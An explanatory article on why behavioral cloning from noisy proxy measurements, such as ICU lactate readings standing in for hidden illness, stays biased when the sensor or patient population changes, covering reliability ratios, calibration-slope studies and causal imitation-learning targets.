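# Why behavioral cloning from noisy measurements stays biased when the sensor or the population changes

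## Behavioral cloning, measurement error and distribution shift

Behavioral cloning trains a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for each situation, by supervised learning on records of what an expert did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method to Widrow and Smith in 1964. It needs only pairs of situation and action, with no reward function or trial and error. The record may omit part of what the expert acted on, or contain only an imperfect instrument's reading of it. If the instrument or the population then changes, the policy can be wrong in a way that a longer record would not have fixed.

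In a hypothetical intensive care unit, clinicians decide every hour whether to escalate support for a patient's circulation moderately, aggressively or not at all. They base the decision on the vital signs on the monitor and on how ill the patient is overall, which they judge at the bedside. The hospital's database stores the vital signs and the decisions, but its only record of overall illness is an indirect one, the level of lactate in the blood, which tends to rise when tissues get too little oxygen. The lactate value is noisy and arrives late. A developer clones the clinicians' policy from the database and installs the clone in a second hospital, which uses another make of lactate analyzer.

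The case adapts an experiment in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026). They used real hourly vital signs from a public set of intensive-care records. The set contains no treatment decisions, so they simulated the clinicians' decisions with a fixed rule. They also treated lactate itself as the hidden illness and simulated noisy readings of it. In the case above, lactate is instead the reading of the hidden illness. They apply the same notation to a car on roads with varying grip.

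| Letter | Name | Hospital | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | observed state | vital signs | speed, yaw rate, distance to obstacles |
| U | hidden context | how ill the patient is | grip between tire and road |
| W | measurement, or proxy | lactate reading | wheel slip, traction-control activity |
| A | expert action | level of support | braking or accelerating |

The action depends on the current S and on U from one time step earlier, and the newest W available when the decision is made also dates from that earlier step. *The accuracy and timeliness of a Point Of Care lactate measurement* (Ismail, Mackay and colleagues, 2015) documents such delays in two Scottish hospitals. The median time from blood draw to result was 5 minutes on a handheld device and 10 or 11 minutes on the hospitals' blood gas analyzers. When a defect forced staff to send 18 samples to the central laboratory, the median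 for those was 133 minutes.

This analysis depends heavily on the assumption that clinicians respond to U, not to W. On a real ward, clinicians do look at lactate values, and to the extent that they act on the printed number, that number belongs with S.

### Cloning as supervised learning

In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe behavioral cloning as collecting demonstrations, choosing a model and a loss that measures the gap between the model's action and the expert's, and minimizing that loss over the data. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) contains a typical medical example. It divides each patient's history into time steps and trains a classifier with the patient's state at each step as the input and the clinicians' action as the label. The classifier predicts from the most similar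 recorded cases.

Hospitals have a strong reason to learn from old records. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) studies children on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, and it calls active experimentation in the units that treat them ethically and practically impossible. The raw data do not include explicit times for the interventions, so the researchers infer that a clinician acted if, for example, a child's arterial oxygen pressure rises from 50 to 100 mmHg.

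What a clone ends up doing depends on the loss. Suppose there are three actions, and write each as a "one-hot" vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere: (1,0,0) for no escalation, (0,1,0) for moderate, (0,0,1) for aggressive. The squared loss is the sum of squared differences between the clone's vector and the expert's. If the two agree, the loss is 0. If they differ, they differ in exactly two places, and the loss is 1 + 1 = 2. So for a given input x, a clone that picks action a has an average loss of

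2 × (1 − P(A = a | X = x)),

where X stands for whatever the clone receives as input. The way to make this small is to pick the action with the largest P(A = a | X = x), in words the action the expert most probably took in situations that look like x.

In an invented example, the database holds 200 patient-hours with low blood pressure. Clinicians did not escalate in 60 of them, escalated moderately in 90 and escalated aggressively in 50. The average losses for the three possible answers are then 1.40, 1.10 and 1.50, so the clone picks moderate escalation. Bo and Ghassami add that a model that outputs a score for each action, instead of one action, fits the probabilities themselves (0.30, 0.45, 0.25), and taking the highest score leads to the same choice. For an action on a continuous scale, such as an infusion rate, squared loss leads to the expert's average action.

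*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) describes behavioral cloning as maximum likelihood estimation of whatever policy generated the dataset, which here means the habits of the clinicians in that one hospital. The objective has no term for whether their actions helped the patient.

### Hidden common causes, and setting versus observing

In the hospital, illness both lowers blood pressure and makes the clinicians escalate. It is therefore a common cause of S and A, and it is hidden because the database does not contain it. A common cause creates an association between two things on top of any effect that one has on the other. Suppose the 200 low-pressure hours come from a full record of 1,000 patient-hours, with 600 from mildly ill patients, 300 from moderately ill patients and 100 from severely ill patients. Pressure is low in 60, 90 and 50 of these hours respectively. At low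 pressure the clinicians match their response to the illness, which gives the counts above. Severe illness makes up a tenth of all hours but a quarter of the low-pressure hours, so part of the apparent response to low pressure is a response to the illness that tends to come with it.

Observing S = s means picking out the hours in which the pressure happened to be low. Setting it, written do(S = s), means that something unrelated to illness brings the pressure to that value in every patient, while the illness and the way clinicians decide stay the same. De Haan and colleagues explain this with a graph that has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Setting a variable deletes all arrows into it. Without the arrow from illness to pressure, low pressure no longer gives any information about illness. The patients are again 60 percent mild, 30 percent moderate and 10 percent severe, and the clinicians'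 most frequent response is now no escalation. Bo and Ghassami propose the interventional target, which is the response the expert would most often give under do(S = s), as the policy to learn.

An example from de Haan and colleagues shows the same difference more starkly. A clone learns to drive from recorded images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The clone therefore learns to brake when the light is on. But if someone had switched the light on by hand, the driver would not have braked.

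The interventional target is less clearly the better policy for blood pressure. In the hospital that supplied the data, moderate escalation matches the clinicians' choice in 45 percent of low-pressure hours, while no escalation matches it in only 30 percent. The argument for the interventional target depends on settings where low pressure is a weaker sign of illness, such as a unit that gives most patients a sedative that lowers blood pressure.

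### What more data does and does not fix

With 200 low-pressure hours, the sampling error in the estimated 45 percent share of moderate escalation is about 3.5 percentage points (one standard error). With 20,000 hours, it would be 0.35 points. Hours from the same patient resemble one another, so the true errors are larger, but they also shrink as patients are added.

As the data grow without bound, the clone converges to moderate escalation at low pressure. The policy that a learning method converges to in this way is its population limit. If the policy wanted was the interventional target, the population limit is the wrong rule, and 20,000 hours of data only make it more certain that the clone will follow that rule. The persistent bias is the difference between the population limit and the policy wanted, so it depends on which policy was wanted. If the goal was to predict the most likely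 action in the first hospital given the vital signs, the clone has no persistent bias. Bo and Ghassami give a small mathematical example in which a clone that receives S, a clone that also receives W, and the interventional target all differ "even with infinite data".

Epidemiologists know this problem too. *Reflection on modern methods* (Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists five myths, the first of which is that many observations make up for measurement error. *Exposure variables in veterinary epidemiology* warns that very large datasets can produce a very precise but biased estimate.

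### Three forms of measurement error

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, use a standard formula from the measurement-error literature. With U as a number on the same scale as the reading, it becomes

W = ψ + θU + ε.

- Random noise is ε. It averages zero and differs from reading to reading, as when the same person steps on the same scale twice. Pure noise means ψ = 0 and θ = 1.
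- A constant offset is a ψ other than 0. Luijken and colleagues give the example of a blood glucose monitor that a clinic replaces with another maker's, calibrated differently.
- A wrong gain is a θ other than 1, so that the error grows with the true value. People who report their own weight tend to understate it, and heavier people understate it more.

An offset of −0.24 always turns a true value of 4.0 into 3.76, and a gain of 0.88 always turns it into 3.52. Averaging repeated readings removes noise but does not correct offset or gain. Noise is also harmful even when the sensor never changes, because it shrinks the weight that a fitted model places on W.

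Together, ψ, θ and the spread of ε describe the measurement mechanism P(W | U), the probability of each reading given the true value. Gammelli and colleagues similarly divide errors in robots into systematic ones, such as bad calibration, which an engineer can in theory model and correct, and random ones. They caution that the two become harder to tell apart once a robot moves through changing surroundings.

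Comparisons of lactate analyzers show how large such errors are in practice. Ismail and colleagues found that a handheld device read on average 0.03 mmol/L below one blood gas analyzer and 0.24 below another. The gaps grew to 0.12 and 0.53 when samples waited seven or eight minutes before reaching the blood gas analyzers, because blood keeps producing lactate in the tube. The measurement mechanism therefore includes the recording protocol as well as the device. *Plasma/Serum Electrolyte and Metabolite Testing on Blood Gas Analyzer ABL837* (Chen, Fullarton and Chen, 2025) compared another pair of machines on plasma and reported a slope of 0.88 and an intercept of 0.06 mmol/L. This looks like a wrong gain, though noise in the reference machine may account for part of the low slope. *Validation of a novel handheld lactate analyzer reveals concentration-dependent bias* (Meixner, Matzka and colleagues,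 2026) reported an error that changed with concentration in exercise tests, where lactate ranged from 0.5 to 14.2 mmol/L.

These results don't show that a new analyzer usually ruins a policy. Chen and colleagues judged their machines interchangeable, and all 97 samples in the Scottish comparison fell into the same risk class on both devices. But 86 of those 97 were in the lowest class and only two reached 4 mmol/L, so the comparison provides little evidence about patients with high lactate, who matter most. These studies also cover only the analyzer's part of P(W | U) in the hospital case. The other part is the loose relation between lactate and illness, which can differ between hospitals that use the same machine.

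### Two sources of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the probabilities that produced the training data and those at deployment. Some of these differences would exist even if the cloned policy were never used. The second hospital may have a different analyzer, which changes P(W | U). It may admit sicker patients, which changes P(U), or treat them in ways that alter how illness shows in the vital signs.

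The policy's own actions are the other source of distribution shift. A clone that escalates treatment slightly too late lets pressures fall further than the clinicians would have, and reaches states that are rare in the record, where its next errors are likely to be larger. Gammelli and colleagues describe how such errors accumulate. A common remedy is the DAgger algorithm, which runs the policy, collects the expert's choice of action for each state it reached, and retrains the policy on those choices. A robotics laboratory can often do that, but an intensive care unit can hardly let a half-trained policy run to collect corrections. Even if it could, corrections gathered in the first hospital would contain no readings from the second hospital's analyzer.

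Tests on held-out records from the first hospital miss both kinds of shift because those records come from the same analyzer and the same clinicians. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a driving result by Wang and co-workers showing that such tests can mislead. Two cloned policies had the same architecture, but one also received the car's past positions. That policy predicted held-out expert actions better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. On the simulated road, however, it covered about half the distance, 145 against 269, and had nearly twice as many collisions.

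## What sensor noise does to a clone, with the same sensor and with another

Held-out records can't show how badly a clone will do with a new sensor, but in a simple case a few lines of algebra can. Suppose there is no separate observed state S, and the hidden context is a single number x. In the hospital, x could be a patient's illness in points above or below the ward's average, and the action a could be an infusion rate above or below the usual one. The clinicians follow the rule a = Gx, where G is the change in the rate for each point of illness. The database contains a and a reading

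W = x + ε,

where ε is pure noise, unrelated to x. Across patients, x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the noise has a variance of 1. Both follow a normal distribution.

### The reliability ratio

If the clone multiplies the reading by a fixed number, squared loss is smallest when that number equals the covariance of a and W divided by the variance of W. The covariance is G × Var(x), since the noise is unrelated to x and contributes nothing to it. The noise does contribute to the variance of W. The clone therefore learns

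G × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(ε)) = G × 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8G.

The fraction 0.8 is the reliability ratio, the share of the reading's variance that comes from the true value. *Regression dilution bias* (Berglund, 2012) takes its title from the usual medical name for this shrinkage. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025) calls it attenuation bias, the more common name in astronomy.

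The shrinkage occurs because there are more patients near the average than far from it. Among patients with a reading of 5, a few are sicker than 5 and happened to get a low reading, but more are less ill than 5 and happened to get a high one. The average illness in this group is 4, so the clinicians' average action is 4G, which the clone reproduces.

The formula does not depend on the number of patients, so more records only bring the estimate closer to 0.8G. If the goal is to recover the clinicians' own rule, a bias of 0.2G remains.

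In *A Model-Based Approach to Imitation Learning through Multi-Step Predictions*, Balim, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove a result of the same form for linear control systems with normally distributed noise. Their method learns from predicted future states as well as from the expert's actions. One part of the error in the learned gain falls with the square root of the length of the record. The other part is proportional to the sensor noise and does not fall as the record gets longer. They also simulated a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright, with 50 training runs of 100 steps each. Sensor noise raised the largest deviation from the expert's path from 0.192 to 0.262 for behavioral cloning and from 0.167 to 0.213 for their method. The noise was present both in the training data and while the policy was running, so these figures combine the two effects.

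Errors in the recorded action are much less harmful. If clinicians are inconsistent, or nurses round the infusion rate, the actions scatter around Gx, but the scatter averages out and the slope stays at 0.8G. Better labels and a balanced training set would not change this bias, although Ting notes that people often blame noisy labels or too few extreme cases when a model underpredicts at the extremes.

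A larger model does not help either. Ting trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 noisy examples of the rule y = 2x. When the noise was as large as the spread of the true values, the network's predictions covered about half the true range. When the spread was three times the noise, they covered about 90 percent. Linear regression's predictions shrank as much as the network's at every noise level. Penalizing large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not change the shrinkage at any strength Ting tried. The match with the formula depends on the true rule being a straight line. Some robot policies discount noisy readings even more than the formula implies.

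Noise shrinks the coefficients of curved rules more than those of linear ones. If the clinicians followed a = Gx², the best prediction from the reading would be 0.64GW² + 0.8G, so the coefficient on the squared reading is multiplied by the square of the reliability ratio. An earlier paper in Ting's series, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), simulated polynomials up to the third degree. Once the noise exceeded the spread of the true values, the shrinkage was stronger than an approximate formula predicted.

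### Adding inputs without error

A real clone also sees vital signs, which are measured with almost no error. Suppose one of them, s, predicts illness well, so that x = s + r, where s has a variance of 3 and the remainder r has a variance of 1. The variance of x is still 4. The clinicians still follow a = Gx, so s affects their actions only through x.

Since the clone can read s directly, it needs W only for information about r. Subtracting s from the reading leaves r + ε, in which half of the variance is noise. The reliability ratio for W is now 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In general it is

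λ = Var(x | S) / (Var(x | S) + Var(ε)),

where Var(x | S) is the variance that remains in x among patients with the same S. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes the same extension, and cautions that for logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, the formula is only an approximation that works when the effect or the error is small.

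The clone's prediction is G × (s + 0.5(W − s)), or 0.5Gs + 0.5GW. Its average squared error is 0.50G², down from 0.80G². But half of the clinicians' response to illness now appears as a response to the vital sign. If the clinicians also responded directly to s with a strength H, the clone's coefficient on s would be H + (1 − λ)Gb, where b is the slope of x on s (here 1). A noisy reading therefore distorts the coefficients of error-free inputs too. *Covariate balancing with measurement error* (2024) derives a similar result for a method of estimating treatment effects. In that method, the coefficients of the error-free inputs are biased except in a special case, and the bias tends to grow with the noise. In the linear example, the exception is a vital sign unrelated to illness.

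Extra noisy inputs can help if their errors are independent. Ting gave the network 3, 10 or 30 inputs that all followed one hidden quantity, each with its own noise, and the shrinkage weakened as the number of inputs rose. Like averaging repeated readings, adding inputs doesn't correct an offset or a wrong gain that they all share.

### The same clone in four settings

Without the vital sign, the clone is 0.8G times the reading. Suppose it moves to a setting where x still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 but the noise has variance v. Its average squared error, in units of G², is

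(1 − 0.8)² × 4 + 0.8² × v.

The left term comes from responding too weakly to the true illness, and the right term comes from responding to noise. The table compares the clone with two alternatives. The first multiplies the reading by the full G, as a clone trained on perfect readings would. The second is a new clone fitted to plenty of data from the new setting.

| Setting | Best response to a reading of 5 | Error of 0.8G | Error of G | Error after refitting |
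|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sensor, old population | 4.0G | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Noise variance 4 | 2.5G | 2.72 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Perfect sensor | 5.0G | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Old sensor, population mean 3 | 4.6G | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The old clone responds to a reading of 5 with 4G in every row. With the noisier sensor, 4G is too much, because patients with a reading of 5 now have an average illness of only 2.5. The error rises from 0.80 to 2.72. Most of that increase, the part up to 2.00, is unavoidable because the new readings contain less information. The remaining 0.72 comes from keeping the old policy.

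With a perfect sensor the clone does better than it did with the old one, but it still gives every patient 20 percent less than the clinicians would. A hospital that checked only whether the policy had improved would not notice the shortfall. The shortfall is more serious when the action is a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the clinicians escalate treatment whenever x is above 2. The clone picks the more probable action, so it escalates when the average x for a given reading exceeds 2, which happens at readings above 2.5. On the old sensor it misses about 36 percent of the clinicians' escalations. On a perfect sensor it still misses about 33 percent, which are all the patients with x between 2 and 2.5. The perfect sensor eliminates false alarms but barely reduces missed escalations, though moving the clone's cutoff to 2 would eliminate those too.

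In the last row, the sensor is unchanged but the second hospital has sicker patients. Their readings average 3, so the clone's average action is 2.4G, against 3G for the clinicians. The clone pulls every reading toward 0, the average illness in the hospital that trained it, but it should pull them toward 3. Refitting gives 0.6G + 0.8GW, which has the same slope and a different constant. The slope would also change if the patients' illness varied more or less. If the variance of x fell from 4 to 1, the same sensor's reliability ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. A manufacturer can therefore report an analyzer's noise, but can't report its reliability ratio without knowing how much illness will vary among the patients.

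Undoing the shrinkage and using G makes predictions worse on the old sensor, raising the error from 0.80 to 1.00, and with the noisier sensor G is the worst choice in the table. Berglund, who provides software for the correction, also describes situations in which it is not appropriate. G is suited to learning how clinicians respond to illness, but not to choosing an infusion rate from a noisy reading, unless the noise is about to disappear or the population is about to change.

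A policy can also ignore the reading, but whether this helps depends on what has changed. A policy that always gives the usual rate has an error of 4 as long as the average patient stays at 0. The clone's error is larger once the noise variance exceeds 6. But if the population mean moves to 3, the constant policy has an error of 13 and the clone only 1.16. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) studies this choice in simulations where an outcome depends on an observed cause and a hidden cause that has a noisy proxy. If the shift only adds noise to the proxy, a model that uses the observed cause alone remains stable. If the mean of the hidden cause moves, no selection of the recorded inputs gives a stable prediction, because none of them fully captures the hidden cause.

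### Why noise and shift do their harm together

The examples can be arranged by whether the measurement is exact and whether the distribution has changed.

| | Same distribution | Shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measurement | The clone learns G and makes no error | G is still right wherever the training data had examples |
| Noisy measurement | 0.8G is the best prediction that W allows | The best response to W has changed, and the clone still uses 0.8G |

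Bayes' rule explains the difference between the rows. The best response to a reading w is G times the average of x among patients with that reading, and the probability of each x given w is

P(x | w) = P(w | x) × P(x) / P(w).

If the measurement is exact, a reading of 5 means an illness of 5 in any hospital. The population P(x) then has no influence, and the clone can apply the clinicians' rule in a different population. If the measurement is noisy, the illness that a reading of 5 implies depends on both the measurement mechanism P(w | x) and the population P(x), and a change in either makes the old inference wrong.

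Bo and Ghassami accept cloning in the lower left cell of the table but object to it in the lower right. They say that cloning on the raw measurements is often sensible when nothing shifts, and that including the measurements typically helps because they carry information about the hidden context.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they borrow a correction for measurement error from another study. *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design* (2025) considers regression calibration, which replaces each reading w with the expected true value, E[x | w]. This requires P(x | w) to be the same in both studies. For laboratory and similar measurements, it may be reasonable to assume that P(w | x) is the same, but P(x | w) can still differ if the populations do. A clone has the same weakness, since it learns its response to w without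 separating the sensor's effect from the population's.

A change of population does no harm when the noise is Berkson error, in which the true value scatters around the recorded one, x = W + ε, with ε unrelated to W. For example, an incubator's record might contain the temperature setting, while the nurse responds to the actual temperature inside. Among all incubators set to 36 degrees the average temperature is 36, whatever settings the ward tends to choose, so a clone of the nurse learns the full G. *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* (2026) confirms that Berkson error causes no transport problem. Analyzers and cameras mostly have the other kind of error, in which the reading scatters around the true value.

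The result in the upper right cell of the table also depends on the model and the clinicians' rule both being straight lines. In the sicker population, 31 percent of patients have an x above 4, compared with 2 percent in the original one. A straight line fitted to exact readings is still correct for those patients, but a flexible model with few examples in that range could be wrong there. That error would come from a shortage of data, and more records of very ill patients would fix it.

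### Prediction models that change instruments

Medical statisticians have studied the noisy row of the table in detail, using models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome instead of a clinician's action. The same mathematics applies, because in both cases a model learns to use W to predict something that actually depends on x.

The most systematic work is the 2019 simulation study by Luijken and colleagues, the source of the formula for offset and gain. They simulated 432 scenarios. In each, they fitted a logistic regression to 2,000 patients, tested it on 2,000 others with a different measurement mechanism, and repeated this 10,000 times. They judged the predictions by the calibration slope, which they estimated by fitting a new regression to the test data with the old model's score as the input. A slope of 1 means the predicted probabilities are spread out by the right amount, a lower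 slope means they are too extreme, and a higher slope means they are too close to the average.

The slope was always 1.0 in the data used for fitting, however noisy the readings. For models with a single predictor, median slopes fell to between 0.25 and 0.43 when the test readings were noisier, and rose to between 2.16 and 3.16 when they were more precise. Some of those scenarios also changed the gain or added an offset. When only the noise changed, the slopes were 0.38 with noisier readings and 3.11 with more precise ones.

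In the infusion example, the same slope is the new reliability ratio divided by the old one. It is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, for the noisier sensor and 1/0.8, or 1.25, for the perfect one. Luijken and colleagues used noise levels that correspond to reliability ratios of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. For these levels, the predicted slope averages 0.43 over all moves to a noisier sensor and 2.7 over all moves to a more precise one. These are fairly close to the simulated 0.38 and 3.11, given that the linear formula is only approximate for logistic regression.

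A model trained on noisy readings learns to discount them, so it becomes miscalibrated when a more precise instrument replaces the old one. Its predicted risks are then much too close to the average, even though it ranks patients better. With more precise readings and no change of gain, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition got a higher score than one without it rose from 0.66 to 0.75. A validation study that reports only this ranking measure will therefore show the improvement but not the miscalibration. For a cloned policy, the size of the response usually matters more than the ranking, because a dose or a threshold depends on it.

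Luijken and colleagues conclude that the miscalibration comes from differences in measurement between settings, not from measurement error itself. They therefore advise against collecting unusually precise training data if the clinic will not measure as precisely. The infusion example is consistent with this advice, since G, the policy learned from perfect readings, does worse on the old sensor than 0.8G.

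They also simulated noise that depends on the outcome, which could easily arise if hospital staff measure more carefully when a patient worries them. The median slope was 1.86 when patients with the condition had noisier readings than others only during fitting, and 0.55 when they had noisier readings only during testing.

The effects were milder in real data. In *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) used three clinical datasets in which the same patients had two versions of a measurement. They fitted a model with one version and tested it with the other, for nine pairs and in both directions, so only the measurement changed. The slopes ranged from 0.50 to 1.67, but 13 of the 18 were within 0.1 of 1. Both extremes came from the pregnancy hormone hCG, where a model fitted on blood measurements had a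 slope of 0.50 on urine, and a model fitted on urine had a slope of 1.67 on blood. That dataset had only 75 patients, and the interval for the 1.67 runs from 0.83 to 3.47. In the ovarian cancer data, with 5,914 women, the largest effect came from a data-processing step. The original model capped the diameter of a tumor's solid part at 50 mm, and removing the cap at testing gave a slope of 0.71. Shrinking the coefficients with ridge regression did not compensate for any of these effects, which agrees with Ting's result for neural networks.

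Models that predict the time until an event behave similarly. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) simulated 162 scenarios with a million patients in each dataset, which almost eliminated sampling error. The ratio of observed to expected survival was 1.00 with identical measurement and ranged from 0.89 to 1.19 with different measurement. In the worst scenarios, the predictions were less accurate than giving every patient the average risk.

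The recording protocol also includes when and how often staff take measurements. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) trained models on 7,762 intensive-care patients from one institution to predict death in hospital. One version used the measurements' values and trends, and another also used their timing and frequency. Adding timing and frequency lowered the log loss (a measure of prediction error) by 0.0056 for later patients at the same institution. For 43,878 patients in 204 other hospitals, it gave no clear benefit, and the loss rose by 0.0011. When Pike weighted every hospital equally, the loss rose by 0.0034, with a confidence interval just above zero. These changes are small relative to a loss of about 0.29. The hospitals also differed in their patients, so the comparison isolates the effect of measurement less cleanly than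 the hCG swap does.

Pike then deleted measurements at random from the test records. The version with timing and frequency lost its advantage, but regained it when retrained on records with equally many deletions. Timing and frequency also remained useful when Pike trained on the multi-hospital data and tested at the single institution, even after cutting the training set to 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that training data may need to include enough different measurement practices for this information to transfer.

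## How a hidden context ties states to actions

In the infusion example, the clinicians responded only to illness, and the vital sign was useful as a clue to it. In the first hospital, blood pressure is both a sign of illness and a reason in itself to escalate treatment. A clone would have to separate these two roles to learn how clinicians respond to low pressure alone, but the database lacks the variable needed to do so.

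### The model and its graph

Bo and Ghassami write the expert's rule as

Aₜ = π(Sₜ, Uₜ₋₁),

where t counts the time steps, here hours. The lag has a natural meaning for the car, since a driver's sense of the grip comes from how the wheels behaved a moment earlier. The learner has only the noisy reading Wₜ₋₁ in place of Uₜ₋₁.

The rest of the model is a causal graph. Bo and Ghassami specify every arrow for their simulation:

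| Variable | Direct causes | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wₜ₋₁ | Uₜ₋₁ | lactate depends on illness, with error |
| Uₜ | Uₜ₋₁, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁ | illness persists and responds to treatment |
| Sₜ | Uₜ, Uₜ₋₁, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁ | vital signs depend on illness, their own past and treatment |
| Aₜ | Sₜ, Uₜ₋₁ | clinicians respond to vital signs and illness |

The arrow from Sₜ to Aₜ is the effect of the vital signs on the decision. But vital signs and decisions are also associated through other routes, including these:

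- Sₜ ← Uₜ₋₁ → Aₜ. Illness lowers the pressure and also makes the clinicians escalate.
- Sₜ ← Uₜ ← Uₜ₋₁ → Aₜ. The patient is still ill an hour later, and the illness lowers the pressure then.
- Sₜ ← Sₜ₋₁ ← Uₜ₋₁ → Aₜ. The pressure was already low because of the illness, and it stays low.
- Sₜ ← Aₜ₋₁ ← Uₜ₋₂ → Uₜ₋₁ → Aₜ. Earlier illness led to treatment that changed the pressure, and the same illness persists and leads to more treatment.

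Aₜ has only two direct causes, so every such route reaches it through Uₜ₋₁. If a researcher could compare only equally ill patients, the remaining association between pressure and treatment would be the effect of pressure on the decision. Comparing patients with the same lactate reading only partly achieves this, because they still differ in how ill they are, and those with lower pressure are sicker on average.

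The arrows missing from the graph are also assumptions. One is that earlier vital signs don't directly influence the decision, which would be wrong if clinicians react to falling blood pressure as well as to low blood pressure. Another is that, given the illness, vital signs carry no further information about the lactate reading. That would be wrong if, for example, nurses repeated suspicious lactate tests only for patients with low blood pressure.

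In the published simulation, the association between state and action is entirely spurious. The state, the hidden context and the action each have four categories. The expert picks the action with the highest score. The observed state adds 0.15 to the score of its matching action, and the hidden context adds 1.5 to the score of its own. The hidden context therefore always determines the action, whatever the state is. A clone that receives only the state can still find a correlation between state and action, because the hidden context also influences the state.

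### One rule, three averages

Both clones and the interventional target can be written as the same expert rule, averaged over different distributions of the hidden context. For a given state s, each level of illness u leads to one action, π(s, u). The probability of an action is then the total probability of all the illness levels that lead to it:

- State-only clone: P(A = a | s) = Σ P(u | s), summed over every u with π(s, u) = a.
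- State-and-measurement clone: the same sum with P(u | s, v), where v is the previous state together with the reading W.
- Interventional target: the same sum with P(u).

Each policy picks the action with the highest total. The 200 low-pressure hours from the first hospital show how much the results can differ. The clinicians there match their response to the illness, which is mild in 60 of those hours, moderate in 90 and severe in 50. Suppose the lactate reading is high in 5 percent of the mild hours, 40 percent of the moderate hours and 80 percent of the severe hours. This example leaves out the previous state for simplicity.

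| Policy at low pressure | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only clone | 30% | 45% | 25% | moderate escalation |
| State-and-measurement clone, low lactate | 47% | 45% | 8% | no escalation |
| State-and-measurement clone, high lactate | 4% | 46% | 51% | aggressive escalation |
| Interventional target | 60% | 30% | 10% | no escalation |

The state-and-measurement clone agrees with the clinicians in 97 of the 200 hours, the state-only clone in 90 and the interventional target in 60.

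The interventional target uses P(u) because setting the pressure, unlike observing it, gives no information about illness. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) applies the same rule to actions that a model generates itself. In its example, an expert who knows which of two boxes contains a prize always opens that box. Anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can conclude that the prize is in it. But if someone who doesn't know where the prize is opens box 1, the probability that it contains the prize is still one half.

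*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) also averages over the hidden context. Its target is the expert's rule averaged over P(u | h), where h is the full history of recorded states and actions. This is more like the state-and-measurement clone than the interventional target. Shao et al. choose it because no other policy based on the history comes closer to the expert's in squared error.

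Shao and colleagues also allow for a disturbance that even the expert doesn't know about. In their example, an airline's staff set profit margins knowing the season and upcoming events, which the dataset omits. The recorded ticket price also includes operating costs that the staff didn't know. These costs persist and affect later states, so the history contains clues to them. A clone trained on the history therefore learns the desired average plus the expected disturbance, and its policy is biased even when the setting doesn't change. Bo and Ghassami's expert rule has no such disturbance, so the confounding in their model comes only from a context the expert knows.

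### When the policies agree

By Bo and Ghassami's Proposition 3.4, the state-only clone matches the interventional target if U is independent of S, and the state-and-measurement clone matches it if U is independent of S, the previous state and W taken together. Both results hold apart from ties between equally probable actions. In each case, conditioning on the clone's inputs doesn't change the distribution of illness from P(u), so the sums above are equal.

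Neither condition is plausible in the hospital. Blood pressure changes with illness, which is part of the reason hospitals monitor it. The condition for the state-and-measurement clone is even less plausible, because it requires the lactate reading to carry no information about illness, and then there would be no reason to include it. The policies also agree in the trivial case where the expert ignores the hidden context.

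These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because a policy picks only the most probable action, and the probabilities can differ without changing that choice. In the other 800 hours from the first hospital, pressure is not low, and the illness is mild in 540, moderate in 210 and severe in 50. If clinicians match their response to the illness there too, the probability of no escalation is 67.5 percent under the state-only clone and 60 percent under the interventional target, so both choose no escalation. Bo and Ghassami call such agreement rare, which is fair for whole policies, but two policies that differ somewhere can still agree in most of the situations that occur.

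Matching the interventional target is also different from performing as well as the expert. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a clone achieves the expert's expected reward if no hidden common cause influences the actions and the clone's inputs include every recorded variable on which the expert acted. The textbook example of failure comes from *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022). Drones film cars on a highway from above, so the footage shows each car's position and speed but not its tail light, which the driver behind uses.

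In the numerical version, every variable is 0 or 1, and the driver always chooses the action that suits the light, earning a reward of 1. Given the positions and speeds, the driver accelerates half the time. The clone matches this frequency exactly, but its actions are independent of the light, so its average reward is 0.5.

In this example, the light is independent of the recorded positions and speeds, so there is no spurious association between state and action, and the interventional target would also earn only 0.5. Cloning does poorly because the light affects both the action and the reward. Zhang and colleagues show that cloning from positions and speeds would be enough if the light did not affect the reward. In the hospital, illness influences both the decision and the patient's later condition, so both problems are present. The interventional target addresses only the spurious association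 and does not restore the information that the clinicians had.

### Three decision boundaries

With normally distributed variables, the differences between the policies become simple lines. Bo and Ghassami work through this case with general coefficients. The version here sets the population mean to 0 and all variances and coefficients to 1:

U ~ N(0, 1), S = U + noise, W = U + noise.

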